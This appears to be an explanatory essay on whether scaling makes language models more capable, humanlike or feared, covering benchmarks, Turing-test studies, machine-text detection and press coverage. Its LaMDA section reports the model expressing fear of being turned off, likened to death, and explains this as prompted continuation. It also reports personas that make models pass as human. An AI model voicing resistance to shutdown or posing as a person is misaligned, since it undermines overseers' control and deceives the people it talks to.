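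Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) later found that how reliably a model's performance rises with training compute depends on how performance is measured. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, they tracked individual multiple-choice questions across five families of models. The first measure was the logarithm of the right answer's raw probability, among everything the model could have written. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, this rose reliably with compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Only about 40% met the same threshold when the measure was the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, and fewer did when answers were simply marked right or wrong.

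The reason is that a multiple-choice score also depends on the wrong options. In this invented example, a larger model gives the right answer twice the probability that a smaller one does:

| | Right option | Wrong option A | Wrong option B | Wrong option C | Share of the right option | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 40% | Right |
| Larger model | 4% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 40% | Wrong |

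The larger model has learned more about the answer, but it has also learned something that makes it give option A a higher probability. The right option's share of the probability has not changed, and the model's score has fallen. To forecast the score, a researcher would also have to forecast the probability of every wrong option.

This also weakens Du and colleagues' test. Their probability measure starts at 25% for questions with four options, which suggests that it is the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options. That share can stay flat while the raw probability of the right answer rises, as long as the probabilities of the wrong answers rise with it. The models could not tell right answers from wrong ones before the threshold, but they may already have been improving in ways the measure did not capture.

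Errors of this kind partly cancel when researchers average over thousands of questions and several benchmarks, which helps explain why Huang and colleagues' results fell so close to a line. A developer can therefore forecast a planned model's average score fairly well without knowing whether the model will be able to do a particular task.

### Equal prediction, unequal ability

Kaplan's reply to Pachocki compares loss with scores on a capability index that Anthropic compiles. The log-perplexities and scores in this table come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply.

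| Model | Log-perplexity | Geometric mean probability of the right token | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either, yet scores 12 points below o3. The gap is smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which predict text nearly equally well and score 130, 133 and 140.

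The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a similar index, reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and by 6 points a year among models that do not reason. At the faster rate, a gap of that size equals about a year and a half of progress.

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Lorica attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. The log-perplexity score misses this twice over. OpenAI measures it before reinforcement learning begins, and the test asks for the next token of a fixed text, with no room for working anything out first. Pachocki grants, as overfeed.news reports, that reasoning in written steps does not lower a model's perplexity.

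In 2024, researchers commonly assumed that a model acquires its intelligence in pretraining and gains little more afterwards. Huang and colleagues gave this as one reason for testing only base models. A gain of 22 points at the same loss is hard to reconcile with that assumption, but it is consistent with a weaker version of Pachocki's view, in which pretraining determines how much later training can achieve. OpenAI built its reasoning models only after GPT-4 had become good enough at prediction to reason in steps, and GPT-3.5 might have gained much less from the same training. A proper test would apply the same post-training to base models with different losses.

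Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* comes closest to separating the two influences. Anyone can download the parameters of open-weight models, so Ivanov could measure their base models directly. The study covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and the log-perplexity of its base model. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

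According to the equation, two models with equally good base models but release dates a year apart would differ by 6.9 points. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. The first figure is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%, so roughly half of the progress would have happened even if base models had not improved at prediction. Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity, which Pachocki has proposed as one way to pace the development of AI, could at most halve the speed of progress if closed models behave the same way. Ivanov is not sure that they do, and 19 models over 18 months is a small sample.

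The same study reduces the doubt about OpenAI's decision to test its models only on code. Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended, and the choice of text made little difference to the result. This is reassuring about open models, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that testing only on code affected OpenAI's results.

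A developer could also deliberately make a capable model worse at prediction. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its log-perplexity on ordinary English would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to words like "zebra". Companies have no reason to do this today, but if regulators limited how low a model's perplexity could go, companies would have reason to look for less extreme ways to raise perplexity while preserving ability.

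### Whether models only recall their training data

High scores would mean little if models had already seen the questions, and some models had. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, a 2020 study of questions about what a pronoun refers to, found that two leading models were 3% to 10% more accurate on questions that resembled passages in their training data. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) searched one public collection of training examples for runs of 13 words that also occur in benchmark questions. It found such runs for 10% of the questions in MMLU, 24% in WinoGrande (another pronoun test) and 98% in ContractNLI (a test of reading contracts). The extra gains of 27 models averaged 6.9 points on benchmarks with at least 20% overlap, compared with 5.0 on the rest.

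The amount of overlap researchers find depends on which benchmarks and training data they compare. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) compared 44,000 benchmark questions with a training set of 100 billion tokens and found little overlap for WinoGrande. It also notes that a shared passage may not reveal the answer. For example, a reading test may pair a Wikipedia article with new questions. But searches for matching words miss paraphrases and translations, so they can understate contamination. Even so, an advantage of a few points is far too small to explain a rise on MMLU from 43.9% to 86.4%.

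Researchers at Apple went further in two papers, arguing that models imitate reasoning they have seen and fail when a problem changes. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned school word problems from GSM8K into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Scores fell, and they fell much further, by up to 65%, when the researchers added an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five kiwis. Critics replied that some of the smaller drops were no larger than chance would produce and that the new problems tended to contain bigger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, but neither objection explains the drop caused by irrelevant remarks.

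*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but above a certain size their accuracy dropped to zero. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen objected that the longest solutions did not fit within the models' output limits, and that some versions of another of the puzzles, about crossing a river, had no solution. Models could write a program to print the moves when Lawsen asked for that instead of a full list.

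The scoring exaggerated the collapse too, for the same reason as in the ten-token table. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take at least 1,023. A model that got 99.9% of its moves right, with independent mistakes, would finish the puzzle without an error only 36% of the time. But the scoring cannot explain another of the Apple researchers' results. One model could reliably solve a tower of five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that takes 11. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and its solution is widely available online. River crossings of that size are rarer. The model did better on the puzzle for which it had probably seen more examples, as one would expect if it relied partly on recall.

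A more recent paper measures this kind of familiarity directly. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared how often each word occurs in a benchmark and in a body of training text, using the formula

unigram cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) is the frequency of the word w in the benchmark and P(w) its frequency in the training text. A low value means that the two use similar words about equally often. Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes, up to 3.36 billion parameters, on four collections of web text. On all ten benchmarks, models did better when the vocabulary of their training text was closer to that of the test.

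The collections also differed in other ways, such as quality and genre, so Kim and colleagues ran a second experiment within a single collection. They discarded the documents whose vocabulary least resembled that of seven chosen tests and trained new models on 70 billion tokens of what was left. As they discarded more, accuracy on those seven tests rose almost linearly, by about 14 percentage points for each bit of cross-entropy. Accuracy on four other tests fluctuated with no trend. Anyone who had looked only at the seven tests would have thought the models were becoming more able in general.

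The finding means that a benchmark score partly measures how closely the test resembles the training text. This isn't cheating, because the filter used word frequencies, not answers. Pupils also do better in an exam that resembles their textbooks. However, the models were tiny by current standards and chose the most probable of the listed answers without reasoning first. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large in the models people use now.

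### Open problems and long tasks

An unsolved mathematical problem is a better test of generalisation than any benchmark, because nobody has written down the answer and a program that could only repeat its training data could not solve it. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The results OpenAI released that month included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns which optimisation problems computers can solve even approximately, and a version of the proof that a computer can check step by step. According to *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

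Some results are less clear evidence of a model's abilities. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Around 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and that OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, the central idea came partly from someone else, though the agents still had to complete a very difficult proof.

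These results also don't show what prediction achieves by itself, because OpenAI's models had also been through reinforcement learning and could use a lot of computing power on each attempt. Mathematics suits that approach unusually well because a proof checker can easily reject a thousand bad attempts, while nobody can check a thousand drafts of a business plan that way.

METR tests models on longer and more ordinary work. It gives them tasks, largely in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by November 2026 it was up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable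 answers. The paper also estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in METR's first estimate, from 2025.

Some sceptical claims have proved wrong. Language models can do more than recall their training data, and they can carry out work that takes hundreds of steps, each depending on earlier ones, which *The Illusion of Thinking* had suggested was beyond them. The objections to benchmarks have held up better, because leaked questions and familiar vocabulary still inflate scores, and a good average is weak evidence of how well a model will do a particular task.

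Reliability also remains uneven. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and reported progress on fewer than one in ten. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. On METR's measure, a model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half of the tasks that take a person that long. If such a model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, its chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours would be 0.5^(t/27). It would succeed nine times out of ten only on tasks of up to about four hours, and 99 times out of 100 only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. These figures are only a rough guide, because real mistakes are not spread so evenly and a model can sometimes notice and repair its own.

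## When readers take machine text for human writing

Most people encounter language models through everyday text, such as chat replies, product reviews and emails, and judge them partly by whether that text sounds like a person. The third claim behind the fear, that a program with wide ability looks human, is about this impression. Up to GPT-3, readers found text from larger models harder to tell from human writing. Since then, the instructions a model receives and its post-training seem to have mattered more than its size. People also credited a program with understanding long before anyone had trained a large model.

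### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each sentence for keywords and applied a hand-written rule for the most important one it found. A rule for "I am" could turn "I am afraid of dogs" into "How long have you been afraid of dogs?" If the program found no keyword, it replied with a stock phrase such as "Please go on". The role suited such a simple program because a therapist can answer almost anything with a question, without knowing anything about the subject.

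In the 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on his program ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after she exchanged a few messages with it. Other users confided in ELIZA too, and some insisted that it understood them. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for this tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling.

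The secretary knew that she was typing to a program, but she treated it somewhat as she would have treated a person. ELIZA had no trained parameters, so a program does not need to be large to be treated this way. But the experiments that compared models of different sizes mostly measured whether readers believe or can recognise a machine's text when nobody has told them where it came from.

### Larger models and more convincing news

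*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) includes one of the earliest such experiments, by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. OpenAI had three versions of GPT-2 write 300 stories each, all starting from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A script removed stray material such as advertisements, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

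| GPT-2 version | Credibility score | Gain over the previous version | Gain per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 | – | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The last gain was too small to be statistically significant, which OpenAI gave as a reason for being more willing to release the largest version. Kreps and McCain suggest that size helped so little because larger versions improved mainly in accuracy, while readers cared more about whether a story was believable and often explained its mistakes away. Human editing could also make up for a weaker model. OpenAI reported that in an earlier survey, which used samples selected by a person, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

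A credibility score measures human likeness only indirectly, since people also write things that aren't credible. The experiment also used only one news story, and Kreps and McCain surveyed readers of the smallest version first and the largest last instead of assigning people to versions at random. The readers' comments are better evidence than the scores. Several suspected "fake news", and one complained that the story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars, but none said that the author might not be human.

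A year later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, tested whether readers could tell the models' news articles from human ones. Each of the eight GPT-3 models wrote articles of about 200 words for 25 headlines from the news site newser.com. Around 80 Americans per model then took a quiz in which about half the articles were human and half were the model's. They could answer that a person or a machine had written an article, or that they didn't know. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, excluding the "don't know" responses, so guessing gives 50%.

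| Model size | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 76% |
| 350 million | 61% |
| 760 million | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% |
| 13 billion | 55% |
| 175 billion | 52% |

Readers scored 86% on articles from a deliberately bad model, which suggests they were paying attention. For the largest model they scored 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 54%, so they may have done no better than guessing. Accuracy was also 52% on longer news stories, real and generated, of around 500 words. The article that fooled the most people was about a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 12% of the answers about it were right.

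The trend is clear but uneven, since the model with 350 million parameters fooled readers more often than the one with 760 million. Here too, the gains shrank as the models grew. Readers' accuracy fell by about 3 points for each doubling of size between 125 million and 13 billion parameters, but by less than 1 point per doubling between 13 billion and 175 billion. This slowdown is weak evidence about the models, because at 13 billion parameters accuracy was already within 5 points of chance.

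*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) reports much the same drop between generations. Untrained readers identified the author correctly 57.9% of the time when the machine text came from GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it came from GPT-3. In the GPT-3 experiment, two thirds of all guesses were "human". By the time The Guardian published an essay by GPT-3 in September 2020, ordinary readers could hardly tell short pieces by the largest models from human ones.

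After that, extra size made little further difference, at least for short news items and ordinary readers. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on news fragments by six models, ranging from open models with about 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o. On a scale from 0 (certainly a machine) to 1 (certainly a human), every model's average fell between 0.44 and 0.55, and the differences between models were not statistically significant. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so the study is weak evidence on how well people tell machine text from human text. It is better evidence on differences between models, though readers who were unsure and left the slider near the middle would have produced similar averages.

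### Turing tests with and without a persona

A conversation is harder to fake than an article, because the other person can ask anything. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Whether a program that wins understands anything is a separate philosophical dispute.

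Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California San Diego, have run the best-known recent imitation games. In the games they described in a 2024 paper, each judge talked to one partner. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitation games, reports that GPT-4 with its most successful prompt passed as human in 49.7% of these games, while real people did in 66%. It also describes a larger game, run by other researchers, in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. Players talking to a model recognised it 60% of the time.

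Jones and Bergen then ran the three-party version, which they first reported in 2025 and later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. A judge chatted with a person and a program side by side for five minutes and had to pick the person. Nearly 500 people took part. Some models received a persona prompt, an instruction to adopt a particular character and writing style. The results below come from UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*.

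| Program | Picked as the human, with a persona | Picked as the human, without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |

If judges could not tell a program from a person, they would pick the real person 50% of the time. When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, they did so in only 27% of its games. The GPT-3 paper had mentioned in a footnote that people might one day do worse than chance because machine text impressed them more than human text.

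A description of a character raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points, with no change to the model's parameters or training. Without that description, GPT-4.5 scored slightly lower than Llama. GPT-4o, one of the most capable models of 2024, did no better than a program from the 1960s.

Post-training probably explains part of this. It teaches models to be helpful, thorough and polite, and by 2025 many people knew this manner from ChatGPT. ELIZA lacked it, and in their earlier study, Jones and Bergen reported that some judges took ELIZA for a person because it seemed too bad to be a modern AI.

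Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, found more direct evidence. They had nine open models write replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained a separate program to detect the machine-written replies. Replies from base models were harder to detect than those from models trained to follow instructions, so post-training seems to make replies less humanlike. A persona prompt may partly undo that effect. The researchers also found that a model with 70 billion parameters was no more humanlike than models with 4 to 8 billion, but they tested only one model of that size and the replies were one sentence long.

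A model's size may still affect what a prompt can achieve. The persona raised GPT-4.5's score by twice as much as Llama's, and no instruction would have let the smallest GPT-2 keep up a five-minute conversation. Playing a character takes ability, which larger models tend to have more of. Readers cannot tell from the table how much of GPT-4.5's lead came from size, because OpenAI has never published that model's parameter count and the two models were also trained differently.

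Bergen remarked that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out for themselves how to do it. A repetition in Finland casts some doubt on this. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and had it write its own role prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. They expected the model to fail because Finnish makes up little of the training data and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language. In 36 games, 17 judges picked the human, 16 picked the model and 3 were undecided.

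With so few games, this result could also occur if judges were right about two thirds of the time in the long run, so it does not establish that the model is indistinguishable from a Finn. Judges who relied on style were wrong much more often than right, largely because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. One judge cited a missing comma and a spoken form comparable to "gonna". Judges did better when they asked about memories and feelings, or tested for known weaknesses of language models. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier game with rock climbers, in which a model had mastered climbing slang but could not talk convincingly about fear.

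### Readers who can still tell

Most people are poor at recognising machine text, and short lessons barely help. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to spot AI-written descriptions of a person and were right 50% to 52% of the time. In another experiment it cites, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. With poems, readers were right 46.6% of the time and rated the machine's poems higher than the poets' for rhythm and beauty.

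Regular use of the models seems to teach people much more. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid readers to judge articles. Half came from publications such as the Associated Press and National Geographic, and half were written by a model from the same headlines. Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing marked 57% of the machine articles as machine-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. They still rated their certainty at 4 out of 5 on average. The majority vote of five readers who often used models for writing was wrong on only one of 300 articles, even though some came from o1-pro, a reasoning model, with instructions to sound human.

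These readers looked for words that models often use, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and for vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that journalists repeat "says" while models use "notes" and "explains". One of the five, who relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing, caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles, 17% of o1-pro's, and none once o1-pro was instructed to sound human. Russell and colleagues had chosen four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of an early participant who did very well. The study therefore shows that some people can detect machine text, but it doesn't show how many people can.

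*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, tested whether leading models could tell from a single document whether a person or an AI wrote it. Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully machine-written texts and misclassified only one of 9,687 human texts. In 2024, GPT-4o was only 55% accurate at this task on a smaller sample. Across 61 models, the ability to detect machine text correlated strongly with general capability. So machine prose still has recognisable marks at the end of 2026. The study did not test human readers, however, and practised readers may find text from the newest models harder to recognise than text from 2025 models. One of the researchers works for Pangram, which sells a detector.

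The assistant's usual style is easy to recognise, but developers can remove many of these marks with further training. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025) compared literary passages by professionally trained writers with passages by AI. When the AI had only received instructions and examples, readers with the same professional training strongly preferred the human passages. After developers had trained the AI on an author's complete works, those readers preferred its passages, especially for their fidelity to the author's style. Pangram's detector caught 97% of the AI passages produced from instructions and examples alone, but only 3% of those produced after the further training.

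This affects the fear of being replaced, because two people can read the same chatbot's answer and form opposite impressions. A translator who edits machine drafts all day may recognize machine writing in every paragraph, while her clients notice nothing. Readers can also wrongly suspect a writer of using AI. Desai and colleagues recall that the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of this in May 2026 and later cleared.

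### Realistic threat and identity threat

Readers who mistake a machine's text for a person's have no reason to fear the machine until they learn that it wrote the text. Psychologists distinguish two ways this knowledge can be threatening. Realistic threat concerns jobs, resources and safety, while identity threat concerns what makes humans distinctive. For example, a translator who loses her income to a model faces realistic threat, but a poet who earned nothing from poetry may feel only identity threat on learning that readers prefer a machine's poems.

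Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, measured both realistic threat and identity threat. They showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. Those told the robots were autonomous reported more of both threats from robots in general, had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both threats helped explain these attitudes, though realistic threat was often the stronger influence.

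This experiment varied how independent the robots seemed, not how human. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten tested appearance in 2016 using pictures of robots, and found that the most humanlike ones caused the most concern about human distinctiveness. A psychiatric review, *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, describes a similar worry when people see conversational AI as having consciousness, emotions or judgement of its own. But none of this work compares language models of different sizes, so the idea that larger models seem more humanlike and therefore frighten users more remains an inference.

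Contact with a model can also reduce the fear. *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023) describes a pilot lesson in which 20 students used ChatGPT and learned about its limits. Their average score for realistic threat fell from 4.17 to 3.73, and their score for identity threat also fell. The students said talking to ChatGPT was more like dealing with a machine than a human. The sample is tiny, and a lesson about limits might have reassured the students whatever the model did. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that people find a program less threatening once they have seen how it fails.

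### LaMDA

In the best-known case of someone attributing a mind to a language model, the person knew he was talking to a machine. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was testing the company's conversational model LaMDA for discriminatory language when he became convinced that it was sentient. He told his managers, and in June he took his claim to the Washington Post. He also published an edited conversation in which LaMDA's replies described being turned off as like death and expressed a deep fear of it. Google said that its ethicists and engineers had reviewed the claim and found that the evidence did not support it. The company put Lemoine on leave and dismissed him in July.

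The largest LaMDA model had 137 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3, but Google had trained it further on dialogue. The conversation also depended heavily on what Lemoine said. Near the start, he told the model he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A model that has learned to continue a conversation plausibly will tend to accept such a premise, much as GPT-4.5 took on the character in its persona prompt. Many people and fictional machines in human writing also fear death, so one would expect a good predictor to express that fear convincingly whether or not it feels anything.

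Lemoine's reaction was closer to sympathy than to fear. He argued that Google should ask for LaMDA's consent before running experiments on it.

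## How announcements and news coverage spread the fear

Few people outside Google had used LaMDA when Lemoine's claim reached the newspapers, so almost all opinions about the model came from press reports. Newspapers were printing more fears about AI even before large language models existed. Since 2019, company announcements, rumours and open letters have attached those fears to particular models, at first using a model's size as the sign of its power. Studies of tone do not find that coverage became steadily more negative as the models grew, and the amount of coverage changed far more than its tone.

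### Newspaper coverage before large language models

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied New York Times coverage of AI between 1986 and 2016. They searched more than 3 million articles and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid readers rated each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and marked any specific hopes and concerns in it.

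The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled after the 1980s. Worries about jobs also rose sharply, while hopeful remarks about AI and work became rarer. Yet optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Both can be true because a journalist can write an optimistic article about medical diagnosis and still mention lost jobs.

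The tripling is based on only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if one of the three readers marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out did not express the concern. But they found a similar rise in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, which makes it less likely that the trend is peculiar to one newspaper.

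The study's data ended three years before GPT-2 was released, so none of this fear came from large language models. Coverage also depended on more than what a machine could do. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of 57 newspaper articles about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Chinese newspapers presented AlphaGo as unthreatening more often than American ones did, though both were describing the same match.

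### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and held back the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave its size, 1.5 billion parameters, and described the model as a direct scale-up of an earlier one, with more than ten times its parameters and training data. GPT-2 could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, but getting a good sample usually took a few tries, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

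OpenAI said it was worried about misuse, and listed misleading news, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam. It did not mention lost jobs, and it counted writing assistants among the benefits. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended the decision to withhold the full model in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, feared that one organisation could fill comment sections with imaginary supporters of its cause. He added that nobody was talking about Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Others wanted the model released, and *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), on the site of the teaching organisation fast.ai, set out a case for doing so.

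OpenAI then treated larger versions of the model as more dangerous. According to MIT Technology Review, it published a version 8% as large as the full model in February and one about a quarter as large in May. VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's explanation that larger models tend to perform better and that it was concerned about people misusing them. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August OpenAI had found no malicious use of the released versions and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. In OpenAI's own credibility test, readers had rated the largest version barely more credible than the next largest. OpenAI released the full model that November.

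### The Guardian's GPT-3 essay

GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and readers could barely tell its short news articles from human ones. On 8 September 2020 The Guardian published an essay by the model under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" People shared it more than 46,000 times, according to *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020).

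The fear in the essay came from the people who commissioned it. They asked for about 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI, and they supplied an introduction. In it, an AI says that many people consider it a threat to humanity and cites Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. GPT-3 continued in that voice, much as LaMDA went along with Lemoine, so its promises not to destroy humans were not evidence of what it would do.

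The essay was also a poor sample of the model's writing. Liam Porr, a computer science student, generated eight versions, and the editor, Amana Fontanella-Khan, combined the parts she found most thought-provoking. If each version had a 30% chance of containing a good opening, the chance that at least one of the eight did would be 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. An editor who combines parts of different versions may therefore get a good essay from a model that seldom writes one.

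The Guardian disclosed all this in a note beneath the text but did not print the eight originals. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) quotes Daniel Leufer, a fellow at the Mozilla foundation, who said that the splicing misinformed readers who would never reach the note. Fontanella-Khan replied that she edits human contributors in the same way. That is a fair description of her job, but the headline attributed the entire article to a robot. She also told Tobitt that GPT-3 would not replace journalists soon, because somebody still has to interview people.

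### The rumour of 100 trillion parameters

GPT-2 and GPT-3 had led people who followed AI to expect each new model to have far more parameters. In August 2021 Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, told Wired that, from talking to OpenAI, he understood GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and would not be ready for several years. *GPT-4*, from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, recounts how its writer published the figure as fact a month later and changed "several years" to "a few years". That earlier article drew 100,000 readers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the number soon afterwards, and the writer corrected it in April 2022.

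The rumour became far more popular after the correction. People were already sharing pictures that compared a tiny GPT-3 with an enormous GPT-4, and these spread much further once ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Two of these images reached about 5 million views on Twitter, and one person who posted such a picture called it frightening. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* quoted a widely shared post saying GPT-4 would make ChatGPT "look like a toy". In January 2023 Altman called the claim "complete bullshit", Futurism reported.

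The pictures would have misled people even if the number had been right. With GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens and 100 trillion parameters, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives

1.69 + 0.007 + 0.251 = 1.95

compared with 2.00 for GPT-3. The average probability of the right token would have risen from about 13.5% to 14.3%. This is roughly what Chinchilla achieved with 70 billion parameters. To make good use of 100 trillion parameters, OpenAI would have needed about 2,000 trillion tokens of text, more than 200 times as many as Meta later used for Llama 3.2 1B.

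OpenAI never published GPT-4's parameter count. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size and training compute. Thompson's *GPT 4* (2023) collects outside estimates, including 1 trillion parameters (from the news site Semafor) and 1.76 trillion. If the higher estimate is right, the rumoured figure of 100 trillion was about 57 times too large.

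OpenAI did not report GPT-4's size and presented the model through test results instead. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) mentions a simulated bar exam in which GPT-4 scored among the top 10% of candidates. Most people have no idea what 175 billion parameters can do, and a parameter count only compares a model with other models. An exam result is easier to understand, and because it compares the model with people who hold a particular job, a law student has an obvious reason to find it worrying.

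### The open letter of March 2023

Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful systems. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asks whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of our civilisation. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 four years earlier had mentioned none of these fears.

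The letter still associated danger with size. Its title referred to giant experiments, and its text described a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". But it proposed a limit on systems "more powerful than GPT-4" without defining power. Nobody outside OpenAI knew GPT-4's size or training compute, so another company could not have calculated whether its next model would exceed the limit.

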